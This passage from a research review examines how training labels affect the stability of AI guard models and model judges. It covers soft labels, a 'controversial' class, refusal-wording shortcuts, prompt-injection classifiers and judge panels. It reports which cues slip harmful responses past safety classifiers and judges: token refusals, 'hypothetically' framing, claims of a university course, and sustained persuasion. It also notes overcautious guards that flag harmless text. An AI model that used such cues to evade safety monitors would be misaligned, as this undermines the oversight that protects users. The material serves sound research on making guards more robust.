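| Soft labels, learned weights | 78.4% | 69.4% | 89.8% | 77.8% |

Simple soft labels clearly beat majority voting only in average accuracy on responses. The other three gains were between 1 and 3 points, which is small given the variation between training runs. Discarding contested texts made results on questions much worse, perhaps because six annotators rarely agree when choosing among 15 categories.

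Learned weights helped most in the worst group of responses, where accuracy was about 15 points higher than with simple soft labels. But the method also used 1,000 examples with verified labels, which the simple soft labels did not. A classifier trained on only those 1,000 examples, with a loss aimed at the worst group, reached 85.0% accuracy on average and 67.1% in the worst group. That beats majority voting on all 28,194 training responses, so part of the gain from learned weights probably comes from access to verified labels. The method also took roughly twice as much computation as the simpler ones.

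Cheng and colleagues assume that every text has a single correct label and that at least one annotator chose it. They use soft labels to find the correct one when annotators are unreliable. Their results do not show that a classifier should preserve reasonable disagreement.

### Soft labels from a few annotators

Few developers can afford 50 judgements per example. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels from one to six annotators by combining their labels with their stated confidence. If an annotator is 70% sure of one class and names a second choice, the first class gets 0.7 and the second gets 0.3. If the annotator names no second choice, the other classes share the remaining 0.3. The final label is the mean across annotators.

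They tested this on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and on articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation. When both kinds of label included confidence ratings, the soft version raised F1 from 73.1 to 73.7 on the tweets and from 69.0 to 71.1 on the articles. Results varied a lot between test splits, so the gain on the tweets may be due to chance. Expected calibration error fell by almost half, from 0.198 to 0.107 on the tweets and from 0.190 to 0.096 on the articles.

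Some of the improvement in calibration may have little to do with the annotators. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of every hard label to the other classes, also reduced calibration error to 0.096 on the articles, but it didn't improve F1. On the tweets, it reduced calibration error only to 0.167 and lowered F1 to 68.8.

None of these studies tested paraphrases in its main experiments. Peterson and colleagues tested unfamiliar images and adversarially attacked ones, Cheng and colleagues compared groups of texts by topic and label, and Wu, Li and colleagues used a test set of texts that annotators labeled confidently and agreed on. Such a test set is good for measuring correctness, but it leaves out the contested texts, where soft labels should affect stability most.

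### Human and model uncertainty compared

Another weakness of comparisons like Peterson and colleagues' is that collecting more judgements for an image can also correct a wrong label, so a classifier trained on the soft label can benefit from the correction as well as from the record of disagreement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*.

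They used ordinary handwritten digits and artificial images that blend two digits. A digit-recognition model had labeled the blended images. They recruited 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits when shown an image, and collected about six sets of answers per image. An "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes" in the soft labels shown below. The majority human answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones.

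They then trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the human soft labels. The table gives the accuracy of one network, LeNet, measured against the new majority labels.

| Test images | Original labels | New majority labels | Human soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agree | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| Handwritten, annotators differ | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
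| Blended, annotators agree | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| Blended, annotators differ | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |

For blended images that people agreed on, correcting the labels produced about 15 of the 19 points gained. For those they disagreed on, correcting the labels and using soft labels contributed about equally. For handwritten digits, whose original labels were already good, the whole gain came from soft labels.

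The effect on uncertainty was larger. For handwritten digits on which annotators differed, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human votes and the model's probabilities was 1.66 with majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. The networks trained on soft labels also varied less from one training run to another, which is a different kind of stability from stability under rewording.

Labels from the digit-recognition model were a poor substitute for human ones. On the disputed blended images, the network trained on them scored 88.0% when tested against the model's labels, but only 56.3% against the human majority. A developer who trained and tested on model labels would see only the first figure. The model's labels also carried little information about which images people found difficult. One of the other two networks tended to be less confident on images that more annotators were unsure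 about, with a correlation of −0.72 after training on human soft labels but only −0.10 after training on the model's.

This matters for guard models because their developers increasingly rely on language models for labels. But the experiment tested only one way of generating such labels, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to language tasks.

### Disagreement as a separate class

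Some recent guard models record disagreement in a third class between safe and unsafe. This could prevent some of the flips that occur when rewording moves a score across the threshold. A soft label of 0.6 keeps a contested text near that threshold, but a model with a third class can learn to classify the same text as "controversial" with 95% confidence, however it is worded. But the third class creates two boundaries instead of one, and texts near either can still flip.

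The Qwen Team added such a class to Qwen3Guard. Its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be disputed across applications. Few examples in the training data had this label, so the team generated more. It split the data into halves and trained two models on each half, one stricter and one looser, by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. (The report is inconsistent about which ratio produces which model.) Both models then labelled the other half, and the team labelled a text "controversial" if they disagreed about it. A larger model then helped correct errors in the labels.

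The procedure finds texts whose verdict changes when the training mix changes. These may often be texts that people disagree about, but the procedure doesn't check this. It could also miss a text that divides people if both models give it the same label.

An operator can count the middle class as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The next table compares the F1 scores of the 4-billion-parameter model, before the label correction, with those of a version trained on two classes.

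| Test set | Two classes | Three classes, strict | Three classes, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis prompts | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of seven prompt sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| BeaverTails responses | 86.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| Average of seven response sets | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

The large gains on individual prompt sets depend on choosing the right mode for each. The average for prompts is 89.4 with the better mode for each set, but slightly below the two-class score with either mode used for all sets. Strict mode gives a modest gain on responses.

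The team's headline averages also take the score from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 90.0 on English prompts this way, but about 86 in either mode alone, below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard.

The team argues in defence that the benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis is strict and the OpenAI Moderation set is permissive, so no single boundary suits both. An operator with one policy and some labelled examples could choose the mode that fits that policy. But the comparison does not include a two-class model with its threshold adjusted for each benchmark. Such a model might achieve much of the same gain, so the results do not show that a third class is necessary.

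The share of prompts that the model puts in the controversial class also seems to vary between languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 in English fell from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode. In Arabic it fell from 88.4 to 43.5, which suggests that the model labels many more of the harmful Arabic prompts controversial. An operator who chose loose mode after testing it in English could let through far more harmful text in Arabic.

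Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, use split votes more directly. They had a language model, GLM-5.1, relabel about 1.9 million examples from existing safety datasets. If the new label matched the original, they kept the example. If not, GLM-5.1 judged it three more times. When those three verdicts were unanimous, human experts reviewed the example and either confirmed the new label or removed the example. When the verdicts split two to one, the example was labeled "borderline".

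The final dataset has 811,897 examples, of which 44,763 (5.5%) are borderline. Liu, Miao and colleagues aimed for about 5% when they balanced the data, so this share is not an estimate of how often people disagree about safety.

The three votes come from repeated runs of one model, so they measure its randomness and are weak evidence of the range of human opinion. If GLM-5.1 calls a text unsafe with probability q in each independent run, the chance of a split vote is 3q(1 − q). The vote is therefore unanimous 25% of the time for an evenly balanced text (q = 0.5) and split 27% of the time for a text with q = 0.9. Using several different models would add some variety, but they may share biases that a vote among them can't reveal.

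### The case for one fixed answer

Critics of these labels can reply that a safety policy should settle disputes instead of recording them. An operator must either block a response or let it through, and two users who make the same request in different words should get the same treatment.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgement, so disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one set of rules, so disagreement indicates a mistake or an unclear rule. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should choose one approach deliberately.

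Safety classifiers mostly enforce a written policy, which favours the prescriptive approach. Suppose the policy allows general explanations of how locks work, and the two annotators who voted "unsafe" had misread it. The correct target is then 1. Training on a soft label of 0.6 would make the classifier uncertain because of their mistake and leave a clearly permitted response close to the threshold, where rewording can more easily change its classification. It is better to clarify the rule and ask the annotators again. If all five then vote "safe", the hard and soft labels are identical.

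The prescriptive view is still compatible with soft labels. Cheng and colleagues assume that each text has one correct answer, as do Wu, Li and colleagues, and both groups found that soft labels helped. Even when the policy fixes the answer, disagreement among annotators can show that the text is difficult and that the majority may be wrong. The amount of disagreement that remains also affects how accurate a classifier can appear on a benchmark.

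The two approaches differ most when a policy gives no answer or when operators have different policies. Qwen3Guard's middle class is meant partly for cases where policies differ. But operators may disagree about a text even when each policy gives a clear answer, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the text is in doubt. A guard that takes the policy as input, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can be designed to give a firm verdict under each policy.

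Developers can also use disagreement to decide which examples need more work. DT-Guard's experts reviewed changed labels only when GLM-5.1's votes were unanimous, while examples with split votes became "borderline" without review. A developer who wanted one fixed answer would send those examples to the experts too, and use their decisions to clarify the policy.

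## Whether training labels teach classifiers to react to wording

Soft labels record doubt about individual texts, but label flips may also come from the training set as a whole. If nearly all the safe examples share a style of phrasing, a guard model can learn to recognise the style instead of the meaning, and a rewording that changes the style may change the verdict. On this view, label flips and many plain errors have the same cause, so better training data should improve both stability and accuracy.

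### How correct labels can reward a shortcut

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a feature in WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guard models. They counted the refusals and compliant responses to harmful prompts under each label.

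| Phrasing of the response | Label "harmful" | Label "unharmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10,651 |
| Compliance | 8,341 | 2,294 |

All 10,651 refusals have the label "unharmful". These labels may all be correct, since a response that only refuses is safe. But a response can also contain both refusal wording and harmful content, and the dataset has no example of this. Feng and colleagues link this gap to how developers build such datasets. Developers often take unharmful responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful responses from models without that training.

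A classifier that called every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would match 18,992 of the 21,286 labels, or 89%. On a test set with equal numbers in all four cells, it would score 50%. A classifier that judged content and was right 85% of the time in every cell would score 85% on both. On a benchmark with WildGuardMix's proportions, it would therefore score lower than the first classifier, even though the first ignores what the responses say.

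Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe when a model can fall back on a surface feature φ(x) of a text x with label z:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The condition is stricter than necessary. If intent fully determines the label, no surface feature can carry more information about the label than intent does, but a model may still learn a surface feature because it is easier to detect.

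A shortcut of this kind could explain why one guard model in Pinneri and Louizos's study classified a stock refusal as safe and a less common one as unsafe. If the safe responses in its training data mostly used stock phrases, the model would rate an unfamiliar refusal as less safe.

### Sensitivity to refusal wording

Feng and colleagues also audited GR-Train, the training set for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Only 114 of the 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts in GR-Train (0.58%) are labeled "harmful".

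They then tested guards on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, the test split of WildGuardMix. For each response, they checked whether adding any of three refusal phrasings changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful while the harmful content stayed the same. The sensitivity measure is the share of responses for which at least one phrasing did so. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that did not refuse anything, because any added sentence might change a verdict. The difference between the two rates estimates the effect of refusal wording itself.

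| Guard | Training data | Refusal wording | Control | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% | 37.01 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% | 16.73 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% | 10.29 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% | 0.29 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% | 1.38 |

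The difference was at least 10.29 points for the guards trained on the two audited datasets and at most 1.38 points for those trained on Aegis2 data. A guard can fail this test only on harmful responses it had already caught. All five guards caught between 65% and 76% of the harmful responses, so differences in how many they caught do not explain the gap.

The comparison is observational, because Feng and colleagues tested existing guards, which differ in base model, size and training method as well as data. Size matters: the smaller GuardReasoner was more sensitive than the larger one after training on the same dataset. For Llama Guard 3, whose training data Meta has not released, the difference was 13.5 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.1 at 8 billion. But size does not explain all the variation, since the difference still ranges from 0.3 to 37 points among the three guards in the table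 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The way a guard receives its task can also affect its decisions. *Safety Reconstructed* tested whether guards confuse judging a response with judging the prompt before it. This confusion changed the decision in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guards, but only 6% for the paper's own guard, which scores how well a text fits a model of each class. Guards with separate templates for prompts and responses largely avoid the problem, whatever labels they were trained on.

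### What Aegis2 added

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia built the Aegis2 dataset, which has 34,248 samples, 17,368 of them with a response. Most responses came from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early open model that complied with many harmful requests. To add examples of safe behaviour, the researchers instructed Gemma-2-27B to avoid engaging with harmful requests in various ways, and it wrote 5,200 responses. Some refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or change the subject.

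Feng and colleagues suggest that this variety explains the low sensitivity of the Aegis2 guards. The explanation is incomplete because the 5,200 responses are all meant to be safe, so they do not fill the table's empty cell for harmful responses with refusal wording. Adding more safe refusals could strengthen the link between refusing and the label "unharmful", though their variety should weaken the link between that label and a few stock phrases. Feng and colleagues give no four-way count for Aegis2, so the dataset may also contain some harmful responses with refusal wording.

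In a more controlled comparison, Ghosh and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with and without the added responses. They measured F1 for response verdicts and averaged it over three training runs.

| Test set | Without the added responses | With them |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 84.7 | 88.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| Aegis2 | 87.6 | 86.6 |

XSTest is built around harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example "how to kill a Python process?". The gain on XSTest and the small losses on other test sets are consistent with the added responses making the classifier rely less on a shortcut that works on ordinary test sets. But the changes are small, and Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether the added responses made verdicts more stable under rewording.

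Correcting the labels had a much larger effect. The human annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a safe refusal could count as "unsafe" because of the prompt before it. For conversations labelled unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models judge the response separately and took the majority vote. In a version of the guard without the added responses or the finer risk categories, going back to the conversation labels cut response F1 from 75.3 to 51.1 on WildGuardTest and from 78.9 to 52.1 on XSTest. The new labels could still reflect any stylistic preferences the three judges share.

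### Why removing a shortcut can lower a benchmark score

Prompts can carry shortcuts as well. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that safe prompts in WildGuard's training data tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands. They measured the link between a word w and a label y with local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

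Suppose half of all prompts are safe, and a word appears in 10% of prompts, and 90% of those are safe. The word's score for "safe" is 0.09 × ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.053. A word that appears equally often in safe and harmful prompts scores zero. The five items most strongly linked to "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, was 98.4% on XSTest, where safe prompts use much the same keywords as the safe prompts in its training data. Its precision fell to 39.9% on OR-Bench, where safe prompts contain more of the words linked to harm. Part of this gap may have other causes, since precision also depends on how many prompts in a test set are harmful, and most of the other guards tested also did poorly on OR-Bench. WildGuard must use more than keywords, because it also caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts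 in XSTest, even though they use the keywords of safe training prompts.

The researchers then tried to reduce the keyword effect without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which removes most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted a share of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At full strength, correcting for words linked to harm raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words linked to safety raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The keywords had been producing correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) found the same for identity terms in a word-list filter.

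Whether a correction raises or lowers the overall score therefore depends on the test set. An image experiment in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Training more heavily on the apparent exceptions raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one to two points. If the majority groups made up 95% of a test set and lost 1.5 points, overall accuracy would fall slightly even if every exception group gained 23.5 points. If the majority and exception groups each made up half of the test set, it would rise by 11 points. The paper reports only one training run on one dataset.

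Feng and colleagues' proposed correction for guard models also works without retraining. It finds and switches off a small set of internal components associated with the refusal shortcut. Across seven guards, average sensitivity to refusal wording on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Among the five guards that also report whether a response is a refusal, F1 for recognising genuine refusals fell only slightly, from 87.1 to 86.6.

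Average F1 for harmfulness fell by 0.3 points on WildGuardTest, which comes from the same source as WildGuardMix, but rose by 2.5 points on the Aegis2 test set and 2.4 on BeaverTails. The two versions of Llama Guard 3 account for nearly all of the gains, although the averages look like the expected pattern. On the Aegis2 test set, the other five guards lost 0.3 points on average. The Llama Guard models caught only about half of the harmful responses in that set before the correction, and 63% and 71% after it. They had become stricter, which can raise F1 and make flips to "unharmful" rarer even if the shortcut remains. Repeating the control test on the corrected guards would help separate the effect of increased strictness from that of relying less on the shortcut.

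### Retraining on rebalanced data

The best evidence that training data can create and remove such a shortcut comes from guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) trained a small classifier on about 77,000 examples. Adding 435 generated examples, mostly attacks in unusual formats, raised accuracy on attacks from 70.2% to 76.0%, but accuracy on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore", fell from 75.2% to 64.3%.

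To find the words responsible, Li and Liu gave the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless examples containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

| Training | Harmless prompts with attack words | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
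|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1,000 harmless examples | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Retrained with them | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

All three figures rose, which supports the view that better data can remove a shortcut without reducing accuracy. Fine-tuning the existing classifier on the new examples worked much less well, reaching only 68.1% on the first group. A standard method for suppressing shortcuts reached 86.7% on that group, but accuracy on attacks fell to 65.5%. Because the test prompts were new texts rather than paraphrases, the experiment measures dependence on particular words but doesn't provide a flip rate.

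Adding harmless examples has had worse results in other studies. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined a model whose training included harmless security documentation labelled as safe. The model followed an instruction to override timeout settings but refused harmless guidance on certificate checks in a development environment. It now reacted to suspicious words when they appeared alongside security terms, rather than everywhere. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) retrained a guard on different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. After training on a mixture with added safe prompts that resembled harmful ones, the guard caught only 4% of one group of harmful requests, down from 24% before retraining.

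Matched pairs may be a safer way to rebalance data, because every alarming word then appears with both labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses pairs in which the harmless prompt keeps the harmful one's topic and, where possible, its vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* tested a similar idea on probes, which are simple classifiers that work from a language model's internal activations. After the researchers removed telltale words, the probes' AUROC (the same ranking measure as AUC) fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the probes now usually ranked harmless texts as more harmful than harmful ones. Training on pairs with shared vocabulary improved the results in a small pilot study.

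*Protect* (2025) used a language model to relabel its training data, which changed about 21% of the labels, mostly by clearing items wrongly marked as violations. If the corrected labels still depend on phrasing, a classifier trained on them can learn to react to wording even though the labels are more accurate.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have rebalanced a guard model's training data and reported both the model's flip rate on paraphrases and its benchmark accuracy. Such a test is feasible, since *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) has already built guard training data from both WildGuardMix and Aegis2. Researchers could train the same base model separately on equal-sized samples of each, and a third time on the WildGuardMix sample with added harmful responses that use refusal wording. Testing all three versions on the same paraphrase sets, and on benchmarks with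 and without the correlation between refusal wording and safe labels, would separate the effect of the data from differences between guard families.

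## Whether panels of model judges give labels that survive rewording

Language models now write many of the labels that guard models learn from. Nvidia had three models vote on responses in Aegis2, and the Qwen Team had several Qwen models vote on unannotated examples. If a model judge mislabels examples because of their style, a guard model trained on those labels can learn the same error. A panel should do better than one judge, but voting only removes errors that the judges do not share.

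### What voting can and cannot remove

Suppose three judges each mislabel 10% of texts, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which happens on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of texts.

Suppose half of each judge's errors come from a cue, such as an opening apology, that misleads all three judges. The cue causes a unanimous error on 5% of texts. On the other 95%, each judge errs independently 5.3% of the time, so its total error rate stays at 10%. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of texts. Five judges would reduce this to 5.1%, compared with 0.9% if all errors were independent. No number of judges would bring it below 5%.

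Taking the majority label of three judges also reduces label flips, but by less when the judges share a cue. If errors affect each wording of a text separately, a single judge gives two wordings different labels 18% of the time. A majority of three does so 5.4% of the time when the judges' errors are independent and 10.9% of the time with the shared cue.

Shared errors also do more harm in training than random ones. If 10% of the labels on a group of similar harmful texts are wrong at random, a guard model can still learn the right verdict from the other 90%. But suppose that 60 of 1,000 harmful responses open with an apology, and the apology leads all three judges to label 50 of them "safe". At least 83% of the apologetic responses are then labeled "safe" under any voting rule, and a guard model trained on them will learn to pass harmful text that opens with an apology.

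### How single judges react to style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 responses. Three people had labelled half of the responses harmful and half harmless by majority vote. A language model rewrote each response as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. A human annotator who had not seen the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the rewritten responses in each style, so nearly every change in a judge's verdict after rewriting was the judge's error.

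The story style had the largest effect.

| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

There were only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five extra misses. Bullet points changed the rate of missed harm by no more than two percentage points for any judge. Still, the story style made three of the four judges more lenient, and any panel of three drawn from the four would include at least two of these three. Eiras and colleagues did not test panels, and their rates do not show whether the judges failed on the same responses.

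In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals instead of rewriting them. Six of the nine added texts made harmful replies sound safer, and three made refusals sound more dangerous. Eight judges labelled each reply with and without the added text. The researchers also gave most of the judges the same input several times to measure how often a verdict changed through noise alone.

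The table covers the two most effective additions to harmful replies. One opens with a token refusal and a "hypothetically" frame, and the other claims the material is for a university course. Each figure is the share of a judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe". The table omits the eighth judge, a simple keyword matcher.

| Judge | Token refusal | University course | Change through noise alone |
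|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general grading prompt | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Most judges' verdicts barely changed, and the two judges whose verdicts did change had different weaknesses. A false refusal or a false claim about a course arguably adds content as well as style, so Zhou and colleagues reported separate results for additions that only changed the tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralising remark. These additions flipped 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. Both rates are small but several times the noise.

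GPT-4o-mini made about a tenth as many errors on the token refusal when the general grading prompt was replaced with a shorter one limited to harmful content that someone could act on. The general prompt already included instructions to ignore tone and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. A developer who labels data with a model should therefore test several grading prompts before paying for a panel.

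### What happened when judges voted

The simplest panel is one judge asked several times. Some variation between identical runs is random, and a majority vote should remove it. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when they repeated a run with random sampling switched off. But voting did little to reduce the errors caused by added text. A majority vote over three runs lowered GPT-4o-mini's error rate on the token refusal only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 gave the wrong verdict on all three runs for 11.9% of harmful replies with the university preface, which is almost as high as its error rate on a single run.

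Different models can help more if different cues mislead them, which matters more than how often they agree. Suppose GPT-4o-mini (with the general prompt), Claude and Qwen take a majority vote on harmful replies that all three originally caught. If the rates in the table apply to those replies, the token refusal could change the verdict on at most 1.1% of them, because Claude or Qwen, which both resist it, would also have to fail. Replacing Qwen with Llama Guard 4 raises the limit to 8.7%, although the figure would be only 1.8% if the three judges failed independently.

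Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested real panels. They had 11 models compare pairs of responses and choose the safer one or declare a tie. Three people had judged each of the 2,303 pairs. One test paired each response with a copy that differed only in a feature irrelevant to safety, such as an added apology, so the correct answer was always a tie. The other test compared responses from two different models and measured how much the same feature changed those models' win rates.

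Adding an apology had the largest effect on near-identical pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy was 97 points out of a possible 100. In comparisons between different models, apologies shifted win rates by up to 15 points, and changing the order of presentation shifted them by up to 29. Rewriting a response at greater length, the change closest to a paraphrase, shifted them by no more than about 2 points. Judges that react strongly to an apology may therefore be fairly stable under ordinary rewording that adds no such cue.

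The researchers then combined judges by majority vote in three panels: the larger model from each family, the smaller model from each family, and three models chosen for their agreement with people, resistance to irrelevant features and opposing biases. The third panel did best and was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than single judges, though it still reacted to apologies and position. All three panels agreed with human judgements about as well as the best single model, or better.

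The biases of the three chosen judges may explain why the problem remained. In the next table, a positive number means the judge preferred the apology or the response shown first.

| Judge | Apology, near-identical pairs | Apology, different models | Position, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |

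Two of the three judges strongly preferred the response with an apology in near-identical pairs, and two preferred whichever came first when comparing responses from different models. Opposite biases can cancel in an average. But in a majority vote, when two judges disagree because of opposite biases, the third decides, so the panel takes on that judge's bias.

The panel's advantage may also be smaller on new data, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose its members using results from the same tests. Choosing the safer of two responses also differs from labelling one response safe or unsafe. For example, position bias cannot affect a judge that sees only one response.

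### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, explicitly separates stability from correctness. It records a judge's first verdict, applies pressure and counts any substantial change in the verdict, whether or not the first one was right.

The study tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, including safety and toxicity. Repeating the question, adding a random string to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. But when another language model tried to persuade the judges over ten turns, they changed between 62% and 91% of their verdicts, depending on the task. Where correct labels existed, the judges switched from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right.

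A judge that resisted one kind of change could still give way to another. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest judge under the trivial changes, reversing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Neither figure measures stability under rewording. The researchers left paraphrases out of the trivial changes because they can alter meaning, and a judge that labels training data normally gives one verdict, unchallenged. They also selected texts on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary data.

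The size of the majority among a panel's first verdicts was the best single-pass indicator of which verdicts would later change. A split vote therefore helps to identify texts with unstable labels, and it requires one verdict per judge.

A unanimous vote is weaker evidence that a label is correct, because judges can all miss the same thing. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven guard models on a benchmark of Chinese prompts and responses. Some prompts asked for an acrostic, a text in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message, and the message was harmful. Each guard caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe acrostics. Even if the guards' successes had overlapped as favourably as possible, a majority vote of at least four guards would have caught no more than about 21%.

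### Majority, any unsafe vote and referral

A majority vote gives missed harmful texts and false alarms equal weight, so a developer who considers one of them worse can choose another voting rule. The next table extends the earlier example. Each of three judges misses 10% of harmful texts and flags 10% of harmless ones. In the last two columns, half of each kind of error comes from a cue that misleads all three judges.

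| Rule | Missed harm, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Missed harm, shared cue | False alarms, shared cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Unsafe if any judge votes "unsafe" | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe only if all judges vote "unsafe" | 27.1% | 0.1% | 19.2% | 5.0% |
| Accept unanimous votes, refer split votes to a perfect referee | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

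If a panel labels a text unsafe whenever at least one judge votes unsafe, it misses almost no harmful texts when the judges' errors are independent, but it flags more than a quarter of harmless ones. When the judges rely on a shared cue, the rule still flags many harmless texts and no longer prevents most of the misses. A guard trained on these labels would tend to be overcautious, and its flip rate under rewording could fall just because it flags more texts, without any gain in accuracy.

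Referral does well in the table because the referee is assumed to make no mistakes. A real referee would make some, and split votes tend to involve harder texts. With independent errors, the referee would have to judge 27% of texts, and the majority is wrong on 10% of those, so referral improves on the majority only if the referee is wrong on fewer than 10% of them. With the shared cue, the referee would have to judge 14% of texts.

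In Yang and colleagues' tests of single guards, PolyGuard flagged 68.9% of the safe responses to the adversarial prompts. A panel that included it and labeled a response unsafe after any unsafe vote would have a false alarm rate at least that high. WildGuard caught 23.1% of the unsafe responses, so a panel that included it and required unanimity for "unsafe" would miss at least 76.9%. Either rule can therefore let one poor judge determine the panel's label, whereas under a majority vote the other judges can overrule it.

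Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured how much a "patch", a small change to a model's parameters, improved the safety of four groups of fine-tuned models. They compared five rules for labelling responses to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. Three model judges (Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) voted on each response. One rule took the majority vote, and an "optimistic" rule called a response safe if any judge did. A third used only the presence of fixed phrases such as "I cannot". The last two used those phrases when they were enough to decide the label, and the judges' votes otherwise.

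The table gives the apparent safety gain from the patch in percentage points.

| Rule | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 1.7B | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | +8.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
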